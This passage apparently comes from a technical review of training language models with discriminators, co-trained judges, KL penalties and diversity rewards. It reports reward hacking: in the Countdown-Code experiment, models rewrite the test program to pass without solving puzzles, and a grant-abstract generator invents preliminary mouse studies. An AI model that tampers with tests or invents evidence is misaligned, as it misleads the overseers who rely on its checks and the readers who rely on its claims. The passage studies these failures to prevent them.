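Larger judges consistently gave better results in RAL. On Countdown, smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse, while the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the checking program after 4,000 steps. But in GAD, making the discriminator at least twice as large lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8 in one case and from 50.8 to 50.5 in another. One possible reason is that RAL skips updates when the judge is too accurate, which may keep a large judge from overwhelming its generator. The tasks also differ. A larger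 model is better at checking a product or a formula, but in open-ended chat it may only get better at recognising the student's style.

### 125 abstracts about oysters

In their next experiment, Bou and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model to write a plausible research abstract, but didn't name a subject. The references were 5,000 medical and biomedical abstracts, so the model could learn the intended field only through its reward.

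One version used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku received a generated abstract and a real one, along with a note that the real ones were biomedical, and had to pick the real one. The generator earned a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise. The reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters.

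Two abstracts from the final step show how narrow the output had become. Both describe exposing oysters to polyethylene particles for 28 days, and both give the average shell length as 57.2 millimetres. Their wording differs enough that a search for copied text might not flag them, and each looks plausible when read alone. Both earned the full reward. Haiku compared each one with a single real abstract, so the other oyster papers had no effect on its decision.

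The other version used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that trained alongside the generator. The share of biomedical abstracts rose to nearly 100%. Diversity, which Bou and colleagues measured by the distance between the abstracts' embeddings, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

The result fits the argument that a fixed score on single texts cannot prevent collapse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The two judges differed in several ways:

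| | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| Training on this task | None | Throughout the run |
| Input | One generated and one real abstract | One abstract |
| Information about the field | Named in the instructions | Only from examples |
| Reward | 0 or 1 | A probability |

Haiku had the advantage of a real abstract for comparison and an explicit description of the field. But a probability gives a generator more detailed feedback than a pass or fail, and Haiku had never trained on the references. A cleaner test would have frozen the Qwen judge partway through training without changing its input or reward.

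### Grant proposals

The hardest task Bou and colleagues tried was writing the abstract of a grant proposal from its title. The references were abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health in the 2026 financial year. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the abstracts, and a 235-billion-parameter judge scored them.

They made two changes to keep the training stable. They drew a third of each batch of the judge's training data from a store of earlier generated abstracts and their references, so that the generator could not go back to an old exploit that the judge no longer detected. They also computed the reward with a running average of the judge's weights, so that the reward changed gradually.

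In a test of the result, evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to say which one was generated. The table shows how often they chose wrongly; guessing would give 50%. The human evaluators had a doctorate in a biomedical field or were studying for one.

| Abstracts from | Five language-model judges | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
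| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| RAL | 35% | 55% |

The human evaluators could not reliably tell RAL's abstracts from real ones, but the generator had already fooled them 44% of the time before RAL training, more often than any of the three frontier models did. The improvement was much larger with the language-model judges, which the generator had fooled at most 4% of the time before training.

During training, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. We would expect this if the generator keeps finding features that fool the judge and the judge then learns to recognise them. The share of judges fooled also rose and fell, so the quality of the final model depends partly on when training stops.

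An abstract can look real without being sound. One successful abstract proposes a treatment for kidney injury and claims that it was more effective than a leading experimental drug in preliminary studies in mice. The generator had received only a title, so it invented those studies. Real proposals often describe preliminary findings, so a judge trained to recognise real proposals may also reward invented findings.

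### Other ways to keep a critic up to date

A critic can learn from newly checked answers instead of by comparing references with generated texts. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems using a reward model that receives the question, the correct answer and the generator's response. At each step, a rule-based checker finds a correct response, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original higher than the rewrite.

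The checker suits this job because its approvals are reliable. In a test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.6% | 34.2% |
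| Updated reward model | 58.1% | 34.9% |

Qwen's accuracy collapsed around step 120 with the frozen reward model, as its reward approached the maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The reward model's own accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 89.7% throughout, so a developer could not have used this test to predict which version would avoid the collapse. The updated reward model beat the much simpler checker by less than one percentage point.

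*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the judge and updates its instructions instead. One model learns both to answer questions and to write a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each question. The judge, which is small, then applies the rubric. A rubric gets a higher reward when it leads the judge to score the model's recent answers well above its earlier ones. Training alternates between writing rubrics and answering questions every 50 steps.

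This approach averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. When Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer first and then froze it, the average was 68.0% or 68.3%, depending on the training examples. That gap is too small to be convincing, because changing how often training alternated also lowered the average, to between 67.9% and 68.7%. Training with a frozen reward model that gives a single number averaged only 59.7%, although that model was much better than the rubrics at picking the preferred answer in standard tests. Fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 led to 66.7%, so most of the advantage over the reward model came from using rubrics, not from updating them.

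The method also assumes that later answers are better than earlier ones. If the generator started to exploit the judge, its newest answers would still count as the good examples, and the rubric writer could learn to reward the fault. A discriminator has reference texts to prevent this.

A third option is to keep the reward model fixed and add penalties as problems appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models to write short stories and to reply to people in counselling. With a fixed reward model and no added penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay". A single reply that begins this way is harmless, so the problem is clear only across many replies.

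The Dynalize method makes that comparison during training. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses, looks for suspicious patterns in those with above-average scores, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. A penalty stays on the list until no response triggers it.

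The table shows scores on separate benchmarks for each task. The later score is an average over the last quarter of training.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, later | Stories, best | Stories, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties raised the best scores and reduced the later decline but did not eliminate it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad habits that Dynalize had found, then used it as a fixed reward again. Generators still learned to exploit it, so one round of corrections was not enough.

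## Can a KL penalty or a fixed set of features do the same job?

Retraining a critic means running a second model, which can make training unstable. The most common simpler safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator moves away from the starting model. It can slow collapse and reward hacking, but with a small coefficient it is often too weak to prevent them. A frozen network can do more if the reward uses it to compare several of the generator's texts, because that reward falls when the texts become alike.

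### What the penalty costs

With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the coefficient. A text that has become ten times as probable as it was contributes $\ln 10=2.30$ nats to the average.

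The probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the resulting chain rule as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence between whole texts is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

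Suppose a model has to write code that passes some tests, and 10% of the time it tampers with the tests instead. For simplicity, suppose also that a single token determines which it does. After training, the model always picks the tampering token and otherwise writes as before. The divergence is $-\ln 0.1=2.30$ nats at that token and zero at every other, so the total is 2.30 nats however long the text is. With $\beta=0.01$ the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the tests is 1. Even if the starting model had tampered only once in a million attempts, the divergence would be 13.8 nats and the penalty only 0.14.

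Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives how far such a behaviour should spread. If a behaviour earns 1 and everything else earns 0, its rate goes from $A$ in the starting model to $\mu$ at the ideal optimum, where

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\ln\frac{A}{1-A}+\frac1\beta$$

For a behaviour that starts at 10%, this gives:

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Rate at the ideal optimum |
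|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 23% |

A KL coefficient of 1 would limit tampering to 23%. But the formula applies equally to good behaviour, so a model that initially solved 10% of its problems honestly would also end up solving at most 23% that way.

### Does the penalty preserve variety?

In theory it does. The ideal optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

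so two texts with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model. With a pass-or-fail reward alone, a generator that always gives one correct answer ties with a generator that gives many. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of variety. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which he calls the filtered model.

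Small differences in reward can undo this protection when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the starting model writes the 100 poems from earlier equally often, and one scores 0.91 while the rest score 0.90. The optimum multiplies the top poem's odds by $e^{0.01/\beta}$, so that poem makes up a harmless 2.7% of the output at $\beta=0.01$ but 99.6% at $\beta=0.001$.

Rewarding all correct answers equally can also leave little variety, because the starting model's preferences carry over. If it gives one correct answer 9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the filtered model gives the first 99% of the time. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective itself causes this loss of variety, whatever algorithm optimises it. They rescale the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability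 to every high-reward region, and report more varied output from language models and models that generate molecules.

Real generators may also be unable to represent the ideal optimum. Dymetman illustrates a possible result with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, as they do in about 35% of the starting model's sequences. The generator chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule directly, but it can satisfy the rule by repeating one token. At $\beta=0.2$, 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222. At $\beta=0.1$, 97% was 000, although nine different sequences earn the full reward. Other weights for the same generator came much closer to the filtered model's variety, but only 39% of their sequences earned the reward, so these weights score worse on the KL-penalized objective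 when $\beta$ is small.

Experiments with larger models have had mixed results. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the KL penalty preserves variety when the starting model is already capable, but somewhat lowers training accuracy. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics with varied prompt templates, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of ordinary GRPO training, but accuracy remained well below that of the paper's own method.

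*ARMOR* (2026) links the penalty's limits to the direction of the divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ averages over texts the generator writes, so abandoning a kind of text adds little to the penalty. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over texts the starting model wrote and grows large when the generator drops some of them. Raising $\beta$ reduced the first much faster than the second. The generator stayed close to the starting model on the kinds of text it kept, but recovered little of what it had dropped.

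### A correctness check multiplied by a discriminator

The most direct comparison between a KL penalty and a retrained discriminator comes from Damani and colleagues. Their method, VARL, pays

$$R(y)=c(y)\,D(y)$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, and $D(y)$ is the discriminator's score. Bou and colleagues' RAL relies on the judge alone, whereas VARL keeps the check and uses the discriminator for whatever the check leaves out.

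Multiplying the two scores means that an output needs both to be high to get a high reward. Suppose an output passes the check by exploiting a flaw in it, and the discriminator gives it 0.05. Adding the scores would give it 1.05, more than the 0.5 for a genuine attempt that fails the check but looks like a reference. Multiplying them gives 0.05 for the exploit, 0 for the failed attempt, and 0.5 for a genuine success with a $D$ of 0.5. The product also needs no extra coefficient to balance the two scores. When Damani and colleagues tried both versions, the choice mattered a lot in a task where the check was easy to exploit, but hardly at all for fixing bugs, where small edits both look human and tend to work.

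Like RAL, VARL skips discriminator updates when the discriminator is too accurate (at 80% or more in VARL) and mixes older outputs into its training examples.

The first of their three experiments was bug fixing, using 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human correction and unit tests. People usually correct a program by changing a few tokens. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), here training on the unit tests alone, also reached high accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch even though the prompt asked it not to. Supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on the human corrections) produced small edits that often failed. So did training on the discriminator alone, which suggests that the discriminator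 had learned what a correction looks like but not how to tell whether it works.

The second was story writing, using 25,000 prompts and popular replies from Reddit. In place of a unit test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided whether the generated story was better than the human one. GPT-5.5 judged the final stories with a different prompt, so that a generator that had only learned to score well with the first judge would gain less. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but less varied stories. More than half of these had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods.

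A 22% win rate still means people usually wrote the better story. GPT-5.5 also labelled the tone and style of every story, so both the quality and the variety results depend on one model's judgments. The labels cover 15 features, including genre, pacing and type of ending, which Damani and colleagues did not tune.

The third experiment used a flawed checker. Countdown-Code is a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model returns two files, its solution and the program that tests it. The model is told not to change the test program, but the checker runs whatever version it returns, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the references and cheated this way in 10% of them. The model trained with RLVR soon stopped doing arithmetic and edited the test instead. VARL raised the share of puzzles truly solved from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training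 with a tamper-proof checker.

### Why the penalty did not stop the cheating

One alternative to VARL is to fine-tune the generator on the references, then train it on the checker with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues tried this with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the generator cheated more than 96% of the time with each, compared with 1% with VARL. In story writing, the strongest penalty made the stories somewhat more human-like but limited the win rate, and the stories were still less human-like than VARL's.

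Damani and colleagues say this happens because the penalty works token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A cheating answer can reuse most of the fine-tuned model's usual tokens and so have a low KL divergence.

The second half of this explanation is right, but the first half contradicts the chain rule. Added up over the tokens, the penalty is exactly the divergence between whole texts, so measuring it token by token loses nothing. In the tampering example, the whole-text calculation gives the same 2.30 nats. Cheating incurs only a small penalty because the starting model already cheated sometimes and because $\beta$ is small. The GRPO formula in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides both the penalty and the reward term by the number of tokens, so the balance between them stays the same.

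Working token by token does cause a problem when programs compute the gradient, because the choice of one token affects how far later tokens diverge. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a penalty on whole texts punishes each token for all the divergence that follows, while a token-level penalty punishes it only for its own. Tang and Munos found that several open-source training programs use the token-level version, which gives only part of the correct gradient. Some implementations do worse by differentiating an estimate of the divergence directly. With the simplest estimate, the gradient averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. With another popular estimate, differentiating at a single token pushes towards a lower $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which is the divergence in the opposite direction.

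These errors do not always matter. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$, the second faulty version achieved about as good a trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct one. The differences were large when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, because the two models started far apart. An error of this kind could have weakened the penalty in Countdown-Code, but even with a correct gradient, the objective's penalty for earning a reward of 1 would have been only 0.023.

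The ideal optimum also suggests why the cheating rate went so high. Suppose the starting model solves a puzzle honestly 20% of the time and cheats 10% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so the penalty keeps their ratio at two to one, and at a small $\beta$ the optimum cheats a third of the time. But if the starting model never solves a puzzle, cheating is the only way to earn anything, and the optimum nearly always cheats. Solving puzzles also takes skill the model has yet to learn, whereas the same edit to the test works every time.

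The experiment did not test a KL coefficient above 0.01, and a much larger one might have reduced the cheating. For the puzzle solved 20% of the time, a coefficient of 1 would give an optimum with 18% cheating and 36% honest solutions. The discriminator separates cheating from honest solutions far better. If the generator always cheats and 10% of the references do, an ideal discriminator scores a cheating answer at $0.1/(0.1+1)\approx0.09$ and an honest one at 1. During training, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back towards zero, as expected once the discriminator had enough examples to learn from.

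By the same formula, the discriminator should allow cheating up to about the rate in the references, so the formula does not explain why VARL settled at 1% rather than 10%. A simple rule comparing the returned test program with the original would also have caught this cheat. The discriminator's advantage is that nobody had to think of the rule first, though it needed mostly honest references.

### Matching features with a frozen network

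Energy-based fine-tuning, from Jelassi and colleagues, keeps the network that represents the texts frozen and still gives a reward that changes with the generator. For a prompt $x$, the frozen network turns a text $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, its features. Training tries to make the average features of the generator's texts equal to those of the reference texts:

$$L=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}[\phi(\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\phi(y)]\,\big\|^2$$

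Here $\hat y$ is a generated text, and $p$ is the distribution of references for that prompt. Most prompts have only one reference, so the second average is unknown. Replacing it with the features of that single reference adds, on average, a constant equal to the variance of the reference features. A constant does not affect the gradient, so training can use one reference per prompt.

The reward follows in two steps. Write $m=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}[\phi(\hat y)]$ for the generator's average features. The gradient of $\|m-\phi(y)\|^2$ is $2(m-\phi(y))\cdot\nabla m$. By the identity behind the policy gradient, $\nabla m=\mathbb{E}[\phi(\hat y)\,\nabla\log\pi(\hat y)]$. Substituting gives

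$$\nabla L=-\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}\big[r(\hat y)\,\nabla\log\pi(\hat y)\big],\qquad r(\hat y)=\underbrace{2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\phi(y)}_{\text{alignment}}-\underbrace{2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot m}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Lowering the loss is therefore the same as ordinary policy-gradient training with the reward $r$. The alignment term is high when a text resembles the reference. The diversity term, estimated from the other samples for the same prompt, subtracts more when the text resembles what the generator usually writes.

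Suppose texts come in two kinds, A with features (1, 0) and B with features (0, 1), and 60% of the references are A. Averaged over the references, the alignment term pays 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so on its own it would teach the generator to write only A. With the diversity term, the rewards depend on how often the generator already writes A:

| Generator's share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
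|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The rewards push the generator towards the proportions in the references without training a critic. The argument against fixed scores does not apply, because a text's score depends on $m$, which changes as the generator changes.

The features came from a copy of the starting model, read at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. During training, the generator wrote four continuations of only eight tokens each for every prompt. The table shows the best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming questions. The last two columns are measured on held-out data, and lower is better.

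| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 | Next-token loss | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.5% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| RLVR with unit tests | 51.0% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 51.0% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Energy-based fine-tuning matched RLVR without running any tests, although RLVR did slightly better on one attempt (52.9%) when it started from a fine-tuned model. More surprisingly, energy-based fine-tuning ended with a lower next-token loss than supervised fine-tuning, which minimises that loss directly. Some energy-based runs also included a next-token term, but a run without one still had a lower loss than supervised fine-tuning, at about 0.25.

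The method also works when there is no way to check whether an output is correct. After training on raw code with no questions or tests, the model solved 52.4% of benchmark problems in one attempt, compared with 46.7% after supervised fine-tuning. In translation, the method scored 0.725 on COMET, a learned metric, compared with 0.717 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.697 for reinforcement learning on BLEU. When both reinforcement methods started from a fine-tuned model, training on BLEU gave a higher BLEU score (0.195 against 0.185) but a lower COMET score.

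These results are only indirect evidence about collapse. Solving more problems within 16 attempts suggests that the attempts differ in useful ways, but Jelassi and colleagues did not measure how similar the generator's texts were. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and listed the short continuations as a limitation.

Their diversity term is also narrower in practice than in the formula. They first whiten the features, which means rescaling them so that a few strongly correlated ones cannot dominate. They show that with only four samples and thousands of features, whitening makes any two samples with different features count as completely different. A completion therefore loses nothing through this term if it is unique among the four, even if it closely paraphrases another. It loses 1.33 if one other matches it and 2 if all four are the same. Results were still clearly worse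 without whitening.

### What fixed features miss

Damani and colleagues object that energy-based fine-tuning matches a fixed set of statistics, whereas a discriminator can learn whatever differences the current generator shows. If the frozen network produces nearly the same features for stories with and without an overused name, the reward cannot discourage the generator from using that name.

A generator can also match a feature's average without matching its distribution. Suppose one feature is 0 for half of the references and 2 for the other half. A generator whose texts all have the value 1 has zero loss on that feature, even though no reference has that value. Jelassi and colleagues answer that with rich enough features, only the true distribution can match every average. They suspect that their features come close to this but have not shown it. In their tests, a network with random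 weights did only modestly worse, and a 7-billion-parameter network did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so it is hard to say how much the content of the features matters.

The objection also applies in part to VARL, whose story discriminator received only short descriptions of the stories. But the discriminator could still change which parts of a description it relied on as the generator changed.

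### Rewarding variety within a group

A simpler approach is to reward each answer for differing from the generator's other answers to the same prompt. In DARLING, Li and colleagues multiply a reward model's quality score by the share of the other answers that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning, so a generator that always gives the same answer gets no reward. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug" and the other two differ from it and from each other, each of the matching jokes keeps two thirds of its quality score, and the other two keep all of theirs.

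They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot prompts, with eight answers to each. The table compares the results with GRPO training on the reward model alone. "Distinct" is the average number of different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. The win rate is from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares answers to everyday requests.

| Training | Distinct, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
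|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Reward model only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept all of it and won more often. Part of the gain comes from no longer dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, a step that can magnify noise. With the ordinary reward, that change alone raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% and the number of distinct answers from 2.08 to 2.28. The new reward alone raised them to 51.6% and 3.35. Most of the gain in variety appeared only when Li and colleagues combined the two changes.

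Results depend heavily on how a method measures differences between answers. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 3.59 distinct answers instead of 5.49. On competition mathematics, this version solved 22.5% of problems in one attempt, compared with 23.4% for ordinary training and 26.9% for DARLING. The model had learned to produce unusual word sequences by switching language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

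DARLING's answers can also be odd. When asked to name a single shop for a leather wallet without explaining the choice, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but justified each at length despite the request.

A reward of this kind has no reference texts to show how much variety is appropriate. Suppose seven of eight answers correctly name Paris as the capital of France and one names Lyon. Each correct answer differs from only one of the seven others, so with a quality score of 1 it receives a reward of 1/7, or about 0.14. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so if the reward model scores it 0.2 for being well written, its reward is 0.2 and it becomes more probable. A checker that gives wrong answers zero prevents this, but few open-ended tasks have one. An ideal discriminator would favour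 Lyon only if the references named it more often than the generator did.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the generator produces it. Among outcomes with a positive reward, probability then becomes proportional to reward, so an answer with half the reward appears half as often. If a wrong answer earned 0.2 and a right one earned 1, the generator would be wrong a sixth of the time. The paper treats the KL penalty as optional in this scheme because it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

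*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) avoids word counts and embedding distances because a generator can exploit them. Its reward compares the stories in a group on genre, style, tone and character names, and adds a separate score for quality. Those four features are easy to interpret, but they don't include the plot. A generator could write one plot as a comedy, a thriller and a romance, with new names each time, and the three would count as different in the diversity score.

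## Why did early text GANs disappoint, and which of their problems remain?

Early text GANs seemed to beat ordinary language models because researchers measured the quality of single texts and ignored variety. When they measured both, next-token training did better. Later systems used steadier training and pretrained networks to catch up, and some did slightly better. Most of the original faults now have partial fixes, but a discriminator can still forget what it learned earlier, rely on superficial clues, and reward the faults of its reference texts.

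### What SeqGAN claimed

Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. They used a network with random weights, called the oracle, to produce 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens, and trained each generator on those sequences. Because the oracle's probabilities are known exactly, they could measure how probable each generator's output was under the true distribution. The average negative log-probability (lower is better) was 8.74 for SeqGAN, 9.04 for next-token training and 8.95 for a policy gradient with BLEU as the reward.

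Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems, 20 each from human poets, SeqGAN and the ordinary model. They attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the ordinary model's. On paragraphs in the style of Barack Obama's speeches, SeqGAN raised BLEU, computed on sequences of up to three words, from 0.519 to 0.556.

None of these tests measured variety. The oracle score is the logarithm of generative perplexity, computed with a perfect scoring model, so a generator can improve it just by producing less varied text.

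### The temperature test

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed how much this matters in *Language GANs Falling Short*. They lowered the sampling temperature of an ordinary model and compared its oracle scores with those reported in several GAN papers.

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Next-token training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
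| Next-token training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Next-token training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The winner in the last row writes a single sequence over and over.

Adding a score for diversity isn't enough to compare models if each is tested at only one temperature. On news sentences, SeqGAN had a BLEU of 0.09 and a Self-BLEU of 0.27, while an ordinary model at temperature 0.8 had 0.32 and 0.41. The ordinary model's sentences were closer to real ones but also more like each other. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted its curve of quality against diversity. If one model's curve lies entirely on the better side of another's, that model is better whatever balance a user wants.

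To give GANs a fair chance, the researchers built their own version from improvements in several earlier papers and tried 300 combinations of settings. The ordinary model got a sixth as many trials but still did better than the GANs along the whole curve, both on n-gram overlap and on two measures that use language models. In the first of these two, a model trained on real text scores the generated text. In the second, a model trained on the generated text scores real text, and it does badly if the generator has left things out.

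The best GANs in the hyperparameter search had the smallest learning rates and a lot of next-token pretraining, so they had changed little from their pretrained versions. The variety of the generated text fell sharply as soon as training against the discriminator began. Two methods that avoided reinforcement learning did no better on news text, so reinforcement learning was not the only problem. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias, the problem text GANs were mainly meant to fix, did less harm than the difficulty of training GANs.

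Their n-gram results are weaker evidence than the rest, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a simple model built from counts of five-word sequences produced very poor sentences but scored 20.67 on BLEU, against 20.73 for real text. But the measures based on language models gave the same ranking as the n-gram measures.

### Steadier training and pretrained networks

ScratchGAN, the 2019 system that learned without any next-token training, showed that collapse was avoidable, as none of its 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed. Its quality was harder to judge because two measures disagreed. Its perplexity on held-out news text was 154, compared with 42 for an ordinary model, though perplexity favours the model trained to minimise it. ScratchGAN did slightly better than the ordinary model on the distance between embeddings of generated and real sentences,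 which reflects subject matter more than grammar. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe this as trading local consistency for global consistency.

Scialom and colleagues got past next-token training in 2020 by changing how the generator samples while it learns. At temperature 1, a long text nearly always includes a few very unlikely tokens, and the discriminator's score then reveals little about the rest. ColdGANs samples at a low temperature, or mixes that with nucleus sampling. It then multiplies each update by

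$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the generator's ordinary probability of text $y$ and $\hat\pi(y)$ is its probability under the cautious sampling. This correction keeps the average update the same as under ordinary sampling. The table shows results for a small pretrained model, T5, on writing questions about a passage and summarising news.

| Training | Questions (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
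|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| GAN, ordinary sampling | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| GAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |
| GAN, mostly nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 40.61 |

T5 generated these test outputs with greedy decoding. Temperature never changes which token is most probable, so the GAN's lead can't come from a hidden drop in temperature. The lead was small, though, and it shrank to 0.37 points on questions and 0.22 on summaries with BART, a larger model.

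*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) used two pretrained networks, GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the discriminator. Crowd workers judged 100 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks, with five judgments per pair.

| Task | TextGAIL preferred | Next-token training preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
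| Sentences using given words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. A prompt gives the discriminator something to check the output against, which may be why the method helped there.

Pretraining alone did not make text GANs work. When Wu and colleagues trained pretrained networks with SeqGAN's method, training diverged, and perplexity was 140, compared with 15 for TextGAIL. TextGAIL also diverged without PPO, which limits the size of each update, and without the human-written texts that initially made up 30% of the generator's training examples. Those texts received a fixed reward, so training on them resembles next-token prediction.

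Pretraining mattered most for what the discriminator could recognise. When choosing which of two endings fit a story, TextGAIL's discriminator was right 79.1% of the time, although it had never trained on that test. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on similar stories scored 69.6% by picking the more probable ending. Without pretraining, the discriminator scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing. The generator trained against this weaker discriminator also scored slightly lower on BLEU than one trained with next-token prediction.

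### When the discriminator wins too easily

Training can fail if either network gets too far ahead of the other. Yu and colleagues found that SeqGAN improved quickly when they updated the generator many times per discriminator update, but the discriminator then fell behind and became misleading. A discriminator that is far ahead is also unhelpful, because it gives every generated text a score near zero. Discriminators can easily get this far ahead with text. Scialom and colleagues cite accuracies of around 97% at telling generated articles and summaries from human ones.

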